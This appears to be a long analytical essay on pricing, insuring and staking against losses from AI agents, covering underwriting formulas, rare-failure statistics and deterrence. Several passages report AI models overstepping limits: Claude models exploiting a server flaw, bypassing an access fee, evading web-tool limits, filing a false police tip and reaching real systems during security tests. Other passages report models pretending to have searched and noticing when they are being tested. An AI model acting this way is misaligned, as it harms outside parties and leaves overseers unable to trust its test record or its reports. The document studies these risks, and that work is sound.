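Some trades bring in money at first and lose it later. A call option gives its buyer the right to buy a share at a fixed price. Suppose an agent collects $300 by selling call options on 100 shares it doesn't own, at a fixed price of $100 per share. A spending cap wouldn't block the sale, because the sale adds money to the account. If the share price rises to $400, the operator has to buy the shares for $40,000 and hand them over for $10,000, for a net loss of $29,700. The potential loss is unlimited because the share price has no upper limit.

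*Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026) examined 26 options-trading systems that use language models. Thirteen could incur an unlimited loss, and 17 could trade without any mandatory human step. Tools from the brokers IBKR and TradeStation require the customer to approve every order, but approval alone doesn't limit the loss, because the customer can approve an order whose potential loss is unlimited. A more reliable precaution is to remove the account's permission to sell options on shares it doesn't hold.

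Leaked data is also hard to value, because the cost of a leak depends on what the records contain and who gets them. An agent with access to 50,000 customer records might send them all out in one message, and nobody could undo the leak. The operator can limit how many records the agent can read, but one leaked password could cost more than all the other records together.

The list also leaves out harm to strangers whose property the agent was never supposed to touch. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models on real websites and servers:

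- exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form
- getting around a token or fee that restricted access to data
- using link-shortening services to evade the limits of a web tool

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Rijo (2026) adds in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the server belonged to a university and that the fee was for a state agency's database.

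Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. On 18 July, the model filled in a sensitive form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, suggesting that it might have information about a killing. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the tip was marked as spam in the site's records and nobody forwarded it to the police. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) gives 7 October as the date Anthropic told the police, 81 days after the model submitted the tip.

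Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact, and this tip probably did very little harm. But the form was free to submit, so a spending limit would not have stopped the model. If detectives had acted on the tip, they could have wasted time or suspected an innocent person, and neither loss would appear on a list of Anthropic's assets. It is also unclear whether the model went outside its task, since it had been asked to invent tasks.

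These cases can't yet provide a failure rate. Rijo notes that Anthropic doesn't say how many incidents there were or how many transcripts it reviewed, and the review is still under way.

An operator can also be wrong about what its agent can reach. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The test instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. A list of reachable systems based on the test's design would have left out every real system on the internet. One of the incidents happened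 in January, but Anthropic found it only in August because its first search had missed its transcripts.

The UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access when it tested Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs it went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That proportion is weak evidence about ordinary agents, because the model was attacking a network and its own usual cybersecurity safeguards were switched off.

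Anthropic has cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring tools work reliably. An operator whose agent needs the internet can instead restrict it to approved sites, using software the agent cannot change. This limits who the agent can harm, but not how severely it can harm them.

### Trace-economic underwriting

A list of what an agent can reach gives the same bound on losses whether the agent reads files or deletes them. Xu and colleagues propose trace-economic underwriting, which also uses the trace, the log of an agent's actions and messages. They calculate risk for each "customer-task-trace episode", one run of one kind of task for one customer. Each episode's record also includes the value of the task, the assets exposed, the cost of a control such as human review, and the loss an insurer would expect to pay.

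The same action can put very different sums at risk depending on the customer. In one set of scenarios, a customer who uses the agent mainly to look things up has $2,000 of assets exposed on average, and a human review costs $20. For a financial-operations firm, the average exposure is $250,000 and a review costs $220.

Each action gets a score from five measures: irreversibility (α), blast radius (β), uncertainty about the action (γ), its position in the run (δ), and how clearly the log would show that the agent caused a loss (ε). The formula is

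r = α × (w₁σ(β) + w₂γ + w₃δ + w₄ε)

The weights w depend on the kind of work, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Irreversibility multiplies everything else, so reading files, which has an irreversibility of 0, scores 0 however many files are involved. Irreversibility is 0.10 for an edit to a file with saved earlier versions, 0.80 for a sent email, 0.90 for a completed payment and 1.00 for a permanent deletion.

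The gate makes sense for deletions and payments but works badly for data. Reading and searching the web both have an irreversibility of 0, even if the search text contains a customer's secret. Querying the state database without paying would probably count as a read. When Xu and colleagues sorted 10,037 public cyber incidents by type of loss, 93% exposed private data or secrets. Most of those incidents did not involve AI agents, but they suggest that scoring reads as zero could miss a common kind of loss.

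The method then combines the scores into a risk score R for the whole run, which is 60% of the average action score plus 40% of the average for the riskiest fifth of actions. It converts R into a probability of failure:

p = σ(6R − 3)

The 6 and the −3 are defaults that an insurer would adjust for each kind of work. A run that only reads data has an R of 0 but still gets a failure probability of 4.7%, so its expected loss is zero only if its estimated severity is zero.

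The expected claimable loss, or what the insurer expects to pay, is

L = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

Here S is the size of the loss if the agent fails, D is the deductible, C is the policy limit, ρ is the share of the remaining loss that the user bears, and v is a discount for weak evidence that the agent was to blame. E is the average over possible values of S. For example, if an agent has a 5% chance of causing a $30,000 loss, and the policy has a $2,000 deductible, a $20,000 limit, a 10% user share and a v of 0.9, the insurer expects to pay 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9 × $20,000, or $810. The expected harm is $1,500, so a stake based on claimable loss would be too small to compensate everyone.

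The premium has a separate charge for very large losses:

P = (1 + θ) × E[L] + λ × CVaR₉₅(L)

The first term is the expected loss increased by a percentage θ, and the second is a fraction λ of the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. The worked example below also adds $50 for administration.

### The worked example and the review rule

In the example, a coding agent fixes how a program reads dates and then runs a migration, a bulk change to a live customer database. Eight of its ten actions score zero. The edit to the program scores 0.081, and the migration, which overwrites live records without a trial run, scores 0.621. The method gives a 22.1% chance of failure and, with $29,200 at stake, an expected loss of $6,453. With θ at 0.05 and λ at 0.3, the premium is $12,324.

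The calculation looks wrong. The riskiest fifth of ten actions is two actions, which average 0.351, but Xu and colleagues use only the migration's 0.621. Using both actions would give a failure probability of about 13%, below their 15% threshold for triggering a control before the migration.

The premium calculation also uses $18,327 as the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. If the agent fails 22.1% of the time and loses $29,200 on average when it does, the worst 5% of cases are all failures, so their average loss must be at least $29,200. Correcting this alone would raise the premium to at least $15,586.

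Either premium is a lot to pay for one database change, and human review would be much cheaper. The rule for review is that it pays for itself if

expected claim without review − expected claim with review ≥ cost of review

A review of coding work costs $80 in the scenarios. It would pay for itself if it prevented 1.2% of the migration's expected loss, but it would usually be a waste of money for a run that only reads low-value files.

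The rule works poorly when the possible loss is far above the policy limit. Suppose an action has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a $5 million loss, the limit is $20,000, and an $80 review would certainly prevent the failure. The review saves the insurer only $20 on average, so it isn't justified under the rule, even though it prevents an average of $5,000 in harm. An operator that wants to protect everyone should apply the rule to the whole loss, not just the insured part.

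### How strong is the evidence?

Xu and colleagues first tested the method on 25,000 simulated episodes. A flat price, the same for every customer of a given product, differed from the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per episode, while their trace-based price differed by $569. Under the flat price, low-exposure customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode, and financial customers underpaid by up to $55,000.

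The simulation makes this result much easier to achieve than it would be in practice. For each episode, the program draws a true probability of failure and then generates the actions' scores from that probability plus some noise. The correct answer is that probability multiplied by an average severity the researchers chose, so the traces contain most of the answer by design.

Real traces contain much less. On 5,000 runs from SWE-smith, a collection of coding-agent traces, the method ranked a failed run as riskier than a successful one 63.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The risk score R alone reached only 54.8%. Xu and colleagues report fitting only the two numbers in the probability formula, but changing those can't improve the order in which R ranks runs, so the 63.7% result must have used something else.

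A second test used 1,000 real SWE-smith traces. The rule selected 18.8% of runs as worth the cost of review, and reviewing only those reduced CVaR₉₅ by 72% to $3,069. Intervening whenever an agent used a dangerous type of tool covered 25.7% of runs and left a CVaR₉₅ of $5,018.

The test used real actions but hypothetical losses. The researchers assigned customers and dollar amounts to the traces and assumed how much harm a review would prevent. They used the same estimates to set the rules for which runs to review and to measure the benefit, so the 72% figure assumes those estimates are right. The test does show that better pricing alone leaves the total loss unchanged, since a premium only moves the loss to someone else.

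The expert check has a similar limitation. An expert reviewed labels that the rules had already filled in and accepted 295 of 300 unchanged. Accepting a label is easier than producing the same one independently. The explanation for the loss got a full "yes" in 53.7% of cases and a "partial" in the rest. Xu and colleagues say the check supports the validity of the labels but not the size of the losses.

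The loss sizes assumed in the simulation matter most for the worst case. A failed financial job costs $501,000 on average, with a median of about $163,000 and a one-in-100 loss of about $5.3 million. The researchers based the size of these losses on a few public cases, including a trading firm's loss of more than $400 million. A wider spread (2 instead of 1.5 on their logarithmic scale) would leave the median unchanged but raise the one-in-100 loss to about $17 million. There is too little claims data to tell which spread is closer to reality, and any estimate of rare losses has this problem.

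Even with the assumed losses, charging for the worst cases was difficult. With λ at 0.3, premiums covered claims and running costs in only 23.8% of simulated portfolios. Raising λ to 1 increased the share to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought cover. These figures assume that the insurer has no other capital.

### Insuring a role instead of an agent

Xu and colleagues argue that an insurer can cover an agent in a defined role but not an unrestricted, general-purpose agent. A defined role has a fixed category of task, limited permissions, and runs that an insurer can compare. Code maintenance can be such a role, but open-ended exploration and work in which the agent creates new goals for itself can't.

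They support this with a theorem about how many past episodes an insurer needs before trace-based pricing is reliably better than one price per product. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number grows in proportion to

B⁴ × Q⁴ × d / Δ²

B is the largest possible claim, Q is the maximum size of the numbers describing an episode, d is how many such numbers there are, and Δ is how much accuracy the trace could add with unlimited data. Restricting an agent's tools and the length of its runs caps d. For an unrestricted agent, d has no cap, so no amount of past data is guaranteed to be enough.

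Xu and colleagues' argument supports a narrower claim than the one they make. The theorem gives an amount of data that is sufficient for pricing, so having less doesn't prove that pricing is impossible. They accept that prediction may be possible in principle, and rest part of their case on whether a customer or claims adjuster could check how the insurer classified a run. The need for that check is a good reason to want a defined role. But insurers already sell personal liability cover to people who can do almost anything in a day, and they manage the risk with exclusions, limits and long claims records.

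The theorem also assumes that B is known. In an insurance contract, the policy limit sets B, but it doesn't cap the harm. If B doubles and nothing else changes, the insurer needs 16 times as many past episodes. Those episodes must also be independent and resemble future ones, which may stop being true when the model provider releases an update.

A written role doesn't guarantee that an agent is restricted. The security tests that reached real companies had a defined task and a stated boundary, but neither held because someone had left the internet connection open. An underwriter would need to test the permissions behind a role before relying on it. The underwriter could also insure an unrestricted agent with a $100,000 limit and know the most it would have to pay, but people harmed by the agent could still lose far more.

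## Why the probability and size of rare losses are hard to estimate

An agent's permissions limit how much it can lose, but an operator can't tell from them how likely it is to lose that much. The operator can try to measure that likelihood by running the agent many times and counting the failures. For rare failures, this takes far more runs than most operators have, and the few failures that occur give little idea of how large the next one could be.

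### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent has completed n test runs without a failure, and each run fails independently with probability p. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

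p ≈ 3/n

If an agent completes n runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. An agent with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of doing so.

After 1,000 runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. If a failure costs $10 million, the average loss could still be $30,000 a run. To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000, the operator needs about 300,000 runs without a failure, and even then the average loss could be close to $100 a run. If one run fails, the bound becomes roughly 4.7/n, where n is the number of runs, and the operator needs about 474,000 runs in total.

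The upper bound is deliberately pessimistic, but the observed failure rate of zero is no better an estimate, since it would make insurance free. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study of ChatGPT, uses a common compromise that adds half a failure to the count and one run to the total. After 1,000 clean runs, this gives a rate of 0.05%, or $5,000 a run in the example. An older rule from Laplace adds one failure and two runs, which gives about $10,000. The same record therefore gives an expected loss of $0, $5,000 or $10,000 a run, depending on the method, with $30,000 as the cautious upper bound. The choice depends on what the underwriter believed about agents before seeing any runs.

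The rule of three also assumes that the runs are independent, which is often untrue of agents. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same assumption, so it excludes agent workflows, where memory and tool use link one task to the next. For example, an agent that saves a wrong account number will repeat the error in every later payment, but even a thousand test runs would not reveal this if each started with an empty memory.

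Failures can also cluster in a few kinds of input. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) varied the details of standard maths problems and found that a small set of inputs caused a disproportionate share of the errors. It sampled more heavily from those inputs to estimate error rates of 0.01% to 0.1%, with a standard error of about 1% of the estimate. Among models that were all more than 99.9% accurate, failure rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4. If each failure cost the same, an insurer would expect to pay up to 2.4 times as much for one model as for another with almost the same accuracy.

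### How large a rare failure can be

Even an exact failure rate leaves the size of the loss unknown. The Pareto distribution is a standard model of heavy-tailed losses. If every failure costs at least $10,000, the chance that one costs more than x is

P(loss > x) = (10,000/x)^α

α is the tail index, and a smaller index means a heavier tail. The 99.9% value at risk is the loss with a one in 1,000 chance of being exceeded, which is $10,000 × 1,000^(1/α). The expected shortfall is α/(α − 1) times as large.

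| Tail index | Median loss | Average loss | 99.9% value at risk | Expected shortfall | Share of total losses from the worst 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $14,000 | $20,000 | $316,000 | $632,000 | 3% |
| 1.5 | $16,000 | $30,000 | $1,000,000 | $3,000,000 | 10% |
| 1.2 | $18,000 | $60,000 | $3,160,000 | $19,000,000 | 32% |

The median failure costs about the same in all three rows, so an operator who has seen a dozen ordinary failures could not tell which row applies. But the expected shortfall is 30 times larger at an index of 1.2 than at an index of 2. At an index of 1 or below, the average loss is infinite, so no premium could cover it unless the policy capped the insurer's payout.

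These figures describe the loss in runs where the agent fails. If the agent fails once in 1,000 runs, a loss above the 99.9% value at risk occurs once in a million runs.

### Estimating the tail from a few losses

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with rare, very large values. In its peaks-over-threshold method, an analyst picks a high threshold, sets aside every loss below it, and studies how far the remaining losses exceed it. A theorem from the 1970s shows that for most common distributions, these excesses follow nearly the same formula if the threshold is high enough:

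P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

σ sets the scale, and ξ determines how heavy the tail is. For a heavy tail, ξ equals 1/α. After estimating only these two numbers, the analyst can extend the curve beyond the largest loss on record.

The tail is hard to estimate because a higher threshold makes the formula more accurate but leaves fewer losses to fit it to. Even if the tail is exactly Pareto, an estimate of α from k losses has a standard error of about α/√k. With 50 losses and an estimate of 1.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.08 to 1.92. For losses that start at $10,000, the expected shortfall could then range from under $800,000 to more than $75 million.

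With 500 losses, the range narrows to between $1.8 million and $5.8 million. But an agent that fails once in 1,000 runs would take half a million runs to produce 500 losses, and few operators could wait that long.

A small sample also tends to make the tail look safer than it is. In a sample of 50 losses, there is a 95% chance that none exceeds the 99.9% value at risk. A firm that sizes its cover to the worst loss it has seen will therefore usually have too little for a one-in-1,000 loss.

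### What cyber losses suggest

Xu and colleagues note that AI agents don't yet have a history of settled insurance claims. Cyber incidents are the nearest substitute, and their costs are very uneven. In *Examining the Costs and Causes of Cyber Incidents* (2016), Sasha Romanosky found that data breaches had a median cost of less than $200,000 but an average cost of nearly $6 million. The average was about 30 times the median, compared with 3.4 times for the Pareto distribution with an index of 1.2.

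Studies of how many personal records each breach exposes also find heavy tails, but they disagree about how heavy the tails are and whether breaches are getting larger. Thomas Maillart and Didier Sornette estimated a tail index of about 0.7 in 2010. With Spencer Wheatley, they later found that the index for large breaches had fallen from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015, which means the tail was getting heavier. Benjamin Edwards, Steven Hofmeyr and Stephanie Forrest, in *Hype and Heavy Tails* (2016), fitted a log-normal distribution, whose tail is thinner than a Pareto's, and found no increase in the size of breaches over a decade. Researchers disagreed this much with ten years of public breach reports, so a few months of agent incidents won't be enough to establish how heavy the tail of agent losses is.

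A tail index for the number of records breached doesn't carry over directly to dollar losses. If the cost of a breach grows with the square root of the number of records, a tail index of 0.7 for records becomes 1.4 for costs. Martin Eling and Jan Wirfs analyzed costs directly in *What Are the Actual Costs of Cyber Risk Events?* (2019), using the peaks-over-threshold method to separate everyday losses from extreme ones.

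Data on cyber losses are a good reason to assume that agent losses have a heavy tail, but not to pick a particular tail index, because most of the recorded incidents did not involve an agent spending money or deleting files with valid credentials. An operator can instead calculate the cover it needs at several indices, such as 1.2, 1.5 and 2, and see how much the answer changes. Where the agent's permissions cap the loss, the tail ends at that cap.

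### Why past runs may not predict future ones

Agents change faster than operators can collect evidence about them. At 1,000 runs a day, 300,000 clean runs take ten months. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months, which would be more than a fivefold increase over those ten months. By then, the operator would probably be using a different model for longer tasks, and the old runs would be much weaker evidence of its risk.

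Failure rates can also change while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour in ChatGPT varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next. OpenAI adjusted the models' standing instructions during those periods, which may explain part of the variation.

Operators also miss some failures. If they notice only a fraction d of them, the upper bound after n apparently clean runs is 3/(n × d). An operator who catches half would need 600,000 clean runs instead of 300,000 for the same bound, and usually cannot know that the fraction is a half. Li describes two incidents that show why. In one, the agent OpenClaw deleted the inbox of a director at Meta, which was hard to miss. In the other, an OpenClaw agent escalated a dispute with an insurance company, which then reopened an investigation. Whether that was a failure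 depends on what the agent's owner wanted, and an automatic check might have recorded it as a success.

Attackers make a fixed failure rate misleading. Suppose an agent mishandles one in 100,000 possible messages. An attacker who finds such a message can send it repeatedly and choose the targets with the most money, so the risk can be far larger than random testing would suggest. According to Li, by February 2026 a review of the marketplace for OpenClaw add-ons had found 341 malicious exploits, which had compromised more than 9,000 installations.

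Finally, tests differ from real work in ways a model can detect. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of conventional test transcripts as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. In tests for misaligned behaviour, the model's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use. If a model behaves more carefully when it detects a test, a clean test record is weaker evidence of a low failure rate than the rule of three implies.

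### Are agents becoming safer?

The best public evidence on the trend comes from two indices that Trout and colleagues built for 2023 to 2025. The incident index combines media reports, lawsuits, and enforcement figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, such as the number of banned accounts. The usage index combines the number of Gemini and ChatGPT users, daily ChatGPT messages, the amount of text models process, and business spending on model access, which gets double weight.

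Incidents grew by about 100% a year and usage by about 350%, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the two years. Trout and colleagues recalculated this ratio with one or two data sources removed at a time, and it fell in 44 of 45 versions. The exception left out both media reports and lawsuits, and had very little data for 2023.

The indices have serious weaknesses, most of which Trout and colleagues acknowledge:

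- They cover only three years, and some sources have no figures for 2023.
- The incident index mixes actual harm with misuse that a company blocked and allegations that nobody has proved.
- Most of the usage figures describe consumers, not businesses that run agents.
- Companies have reason to hide their failures, and the media may lose interest in routine ones.

Removing one source at a time can't correct a bias that several sources share. The only comparison within a single company also shows a much smaller decline than the combined indices, which imply a fall of about 56% a year. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by about 12%. Better detection at OpenAI could account for some of the gap.

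Even if the 80% fall is real, it doesn't account for the size of losses. If the average loss per incident rose more than fivefold over the same period, the expected loss per unit of use went up.

Trout and colleagues argue that the worst single losses are growing. They compare the small Air Canada refund dispute of 2022 with a 2025 lawsuit by Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company. The company blames false claims from Google's AI search feature for the loss of contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. They also point to wrongful death suits against AI companies and to research showing that models' capabilities improved faster than their reliability.

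These cases are weak evidence of a trend. Several are unproven allegations, most involve chatbots, and the Air Canada case was not chosen for being the largest loss of its year. The largest loss on record also tends to grow as the number of incidents rises, even if the distribution of losses stays the same. With a tail index of 1.5, the 3.8-fold rise in the incident index would make the expected largest loss about 2.4 times larger.

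People are giving agents control of more money and more important systems, which raises the largest possible loss whether or not the agents become more reliable. The fall in incidents per use may justify lowering an operator's estimate of how often incidents happen, but not its estimate of the worst plausible loss.

### Using tests in place of claims

An underwriter without claims data can test the agent instead. Ordinary performance tests give some idea of how often it fails. Williams and colleagues tried to make such tests more realistic by replaying real ChatGPT conversations. They cut each conversation off after a user's message, had a new model write the next reply, and counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour to forecast how often each would occur after the model's release. They later compared these forecasts with what happened.

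The forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The least accurate forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it has searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2. An insurer that set premiums using that forecast would have collected about a twentieth of what it needed to pay claims. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated and real environments, which OpenAI may be able to reduce.

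Across the 20 categories, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the rates had not changed since the previous model. They were closer than that assumption for 8 of the 11 categories in which the rate had changed by at least half. The method is therefore more useful for spotting a change between versions than for setting a price.

Williams and colleagues also tested the method on coding agents, which are harder to simulate because their actions change files and other systems. They had a second model imitate the agent's tools, using the original code and records of earlier tool use. A model that compared real and simulated runs mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would give. This is promising for insurers, but even a realistic simulation needs enough runs to detect rare failures. A sample of one million conversations has about a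 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 10 million.

Red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, is better suited to estimating the size of a loss than its probability. If a tester persuades a payments agent to empty a $2 million account, the operator knows that a $2 million loss is possible. The test doesn't show how likely that loss is, because the testers searched for the failure. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of automated red teaming and proposes a method that tracks probability during the search.

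Eshra and colleagues break a rare event into a series of more common ones. Suppose the worst tenth of prompts produce answers above some level of severity. The method searches near those prompts for the worst tenth of that group, then repeats the step. After three rounds, the remaining group represents one in 1,000 of the original prompts. If 20% of that group cause the failure, its probability is 0.001 × 0.2, or one in 5,000. The researchers obtained estimates with as few as 200 evaluations, but the prompts came from an artificial distribution and the failures were very long or repetitive answers. They warn that the results do not estimate how often the failures occur in real use.

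Another approach is to extrapolate from failures that almost happened. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability p that each prompt would produce a harmful answer, even if the model usually refused. They converted p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and took the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory predicts that the highest scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so the researchers extended that line to estimate the highest scores for a larger number of prompts.

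When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst prompt among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is impressive for a hundredfold extrapolation but imprecise for insurance. If an estimated expected loss of $10,000 could be off by a factor of ten, the true figure could be anywhere from $1,000 to $100,000. The researchers tested extrapolations of up to a thousandfold. They assumed that future prompts would resemble past ones, so the forecasts don't account for attackers who adapt.

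In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues measured these small probabilities with fewer samples. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then gave each answer less weight to correct for the change. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to produce a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one-thousandth of a failure. This let them estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. An insurer would need access to the model's internals to use the technique, and providers of closed models rarely give it.

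Their results also show that a single test can miss rare harmful answers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 dangerous requests when asked each one once at its most predictable setting. When sampled 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. Innocent changes to a request's wording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

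Nearly all these methods measure what a model writes. To calculate an expected loss, the underwriter still has to estimate how often a bad output leads to a harmful action and how much money that action loses. Tests can help an underwriter compare two agents or notice that an update has made one worse, but they can't yet establish that an agent will lose $10 million less than once in 100,000 runs.

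### Expert judgement and the nuclear example

Underwriters can also ask experts. In Roger Cooke's method, experts give ranges for the unknown quantity and for test questions whose answers the organisers already know. The organisers then give more weight to experts whose ranges are narrow and contain the right answers about as often as they should. This works best when the test questions resemble the real one, which is hard to arrange for a kind of loss that has never happened.

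Two surveys give some reason to doubt underwriters' current judgement about AI. In one, cited by Trout and colleagues, nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In another, only one in five businesses reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different people and different questions, though, and a business can manage a small risk adequately without a mature system.

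Nuclear power is the usual example of insurers pricing risk well without data. Trout and colleagues call the insurers' pricing "remarkably accurate" from at least the 1970s. The claim probably goes back to *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island*, a 1981 study by the economist William Wood that compares insurers' premiums with the 1979 accident at the Pennsylvania plant.

Wood used a calculation that Herbert Denenberg, a former Pennsylvania insurance commissioner, had made in 1973. For cover between $40 million and $95 million, insurers charged $1,000 a year for each million dollars of cover. Denenberg assumed that 58% of the premium, or $580, was available for claims. The insurers would break even if an accident of that size happened about once in 1,700 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year).

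The damage claims from Three Mile Island settled for $25 million. The accident happened after about 500 reactor-years of operation. Insurance premiums had implied that one this costly would happen once in about 1,060 reactor-years, which was wrong by a factor of about two. The government's safety study had implied a rate of once in 33,000, which was wrong by a factor of 66.

One accident casts serious doubt on the government's figure but is weak evidence about the insurers'. An accident after 500 reactor-years is compatible, at the 95% level, with any rate from about one in 20,000 reactor-years to one in 136. The comparison also depends on the size of the claims. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission later put the insurers' total payments at about $71 million, including legal costs. Premiums for cover at that level implied one accident in 1,700 reactor-years, which would make the insurers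 wrong by a factor of more than three.

The premiums may not have reflected a probability at all. Wood reports that the general manager of the nuclear insurance pools said no company would tie up its money for less than $1,000 per million dollars of cover. Denenberg inferred the one-in-1,700 rate from this same price.

Years of profit did not prove that the pricing was accurate either. According to McClure, the pools that insured damage to the reactors themselves had earned about $47 million in premiums by the end of 1971 and had incurred almost $15 million in losses and related expenses. A single accident could have cost more than twice those premiums. The clean-up at Three Mile Island cost nearly $1 billion, while the property insurance was limited to $300 million.

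The nuclear record suggests that people with money at stake can estimate a moderately large loss better than an official study can, but it does not support the same conclusion for the largest losses. In 1973, insurers would not sell more than $95 million of liability cover per reactor, so their premiums contained no estimate for a $1 billion accident. Similarly, an insurer that limits its cover for an agent to $100,000 could price that cover well for years without learning how likely a $10 million loss is.

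## How large a stake has to be

An operator can often work out how large a stake should be without knowing how likely a rare loss is. The stake needed to deter cheating depends on how much cheating would gain and how often it would be caught. The stake needed to make an operator careful depends on what care costs and how much it lowers the risk. Only a stake meant to compensate for losses requires an estimate of the worst plausible loss.

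Suppose an operator's agent pays bills from a client's account. The operator could divert $10,000 to itself, and someone would trace the theft a quarter of the time. An accident, such as paying a forged invoice, could cost the client $200,000. For $50 a job, the operator could have a person check the invoices, which would lower the chance of that accident by half a percentage point.

### Deterring deliberate cheating

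Let G be the gain from cheating, q the probability of detection and S the stake. If the operator keeps the gain even when someone catches it, cheating earns an average of

G − q × S

Cheating stops being profitable once S reaches G/q. For a $10,000 theft with a 25% chance of detection, that is $40,000.

Cochinescu (2026), in *ECO/CPO-DAG*, derives the same condition for supply chains, where a counterfeit part may already be in a machine before anyone notices. If detection also reverses the gain, the operator profits only when it isn't caught, and the required stake falls to G × (1 − q)/q, or $30,000. Cochinescu treats the larger figure as the cautious choice, which makes sense for agents that send irreversible payments.

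The required stake rises quickly as detection gets worse. With a 1% chance of detection, it takes a $1 million stake to deter a $10,000 theft, and improving detection would usually be cheaper. A small fixed deposit does very little to deter theft. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for economies of autonomous agents, describes its prototype's registration stake of about $2.50 as a negligible deterrent to attackers with high-value targets.

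Collusion can raise or lower the required stake. If four operators split one $10,000 gain, each gains $2,500 and needs a stake of only $10,000. Cochinescu calls this a best case. Operators that cheat together can also cover for one another, which lowers q and raises the stake each one needs.

False alarms raise the required stake too. If a detector wrongly accuses honest operators with probability a, honesty costs an average of a × S and cheating costs q × S. Only the difference deters anyone, so the stake has to be at least

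G/(q − a)

*Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (2026) makes this adjustment for a network of sensors. In one of its cases, the detector catches manipulation 7.7% of the time and has a false-alarm rate of 5%. The stake then has to be 37 times the gain, compared with 13 times based on the detection rate alone.

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) presents software that checks an agent's logs against its provider's promises, such as never emailing anyone outside a list. In tests, the software found a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one, with a false-positive rate of 6.7%. When the agents recorded permissions and actions in a structured form, the figures were 79.8% and 7.4%. At those rates, deterring a $10,000 theft takes a stake of about $17,600 with the original logs and $13,800 with the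 structured ones.

The real figures would be higher, because the software checks a run only after a user notices something and files a claim. False positives would also cost honest providers money. If users challenged every honest run, a provider with a $13,800 payout and a 7.4% false-positive rate would lose about $1,020 a run on average. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues discourage such claims by making the user post a bond, which goes to the provider if the claim fails.

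### Paying for the loss

To compensate the client fully, the stake has to equal the loss L, which is $200,000 in the example. Better detection doesn't reduce this amount, though a client who never discovers the loss collects nothing.

*Insured Agents* (Hu and Chen, 2026) proposes that an insurer post a stake on the agent's behalf in exchange for a premium. The insurer's stake must be at least L, and the agent's own stake plus the value of its future business must exceed G. These conditions assume a verifier that never makes a mistake. If the chance of detection were only 25%, the agent's stake and future business would together have to be worth $40,000. If the operator would lose $25,000 of future business by getting caught, a $15,000 stake would be enough.

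### Making care worthwhile

If a precaution costs c and lowers the chance of losing a stake S by d, it saves the operator an average of d × S. The operator has a financial reason to take it once S reaches c/d. The $50 invoice check lowers the chance by 0.005, so it needs a stake of $10,000. A $2,000 precaution that lowered the chance by the same amount would need a stake of $400,000.

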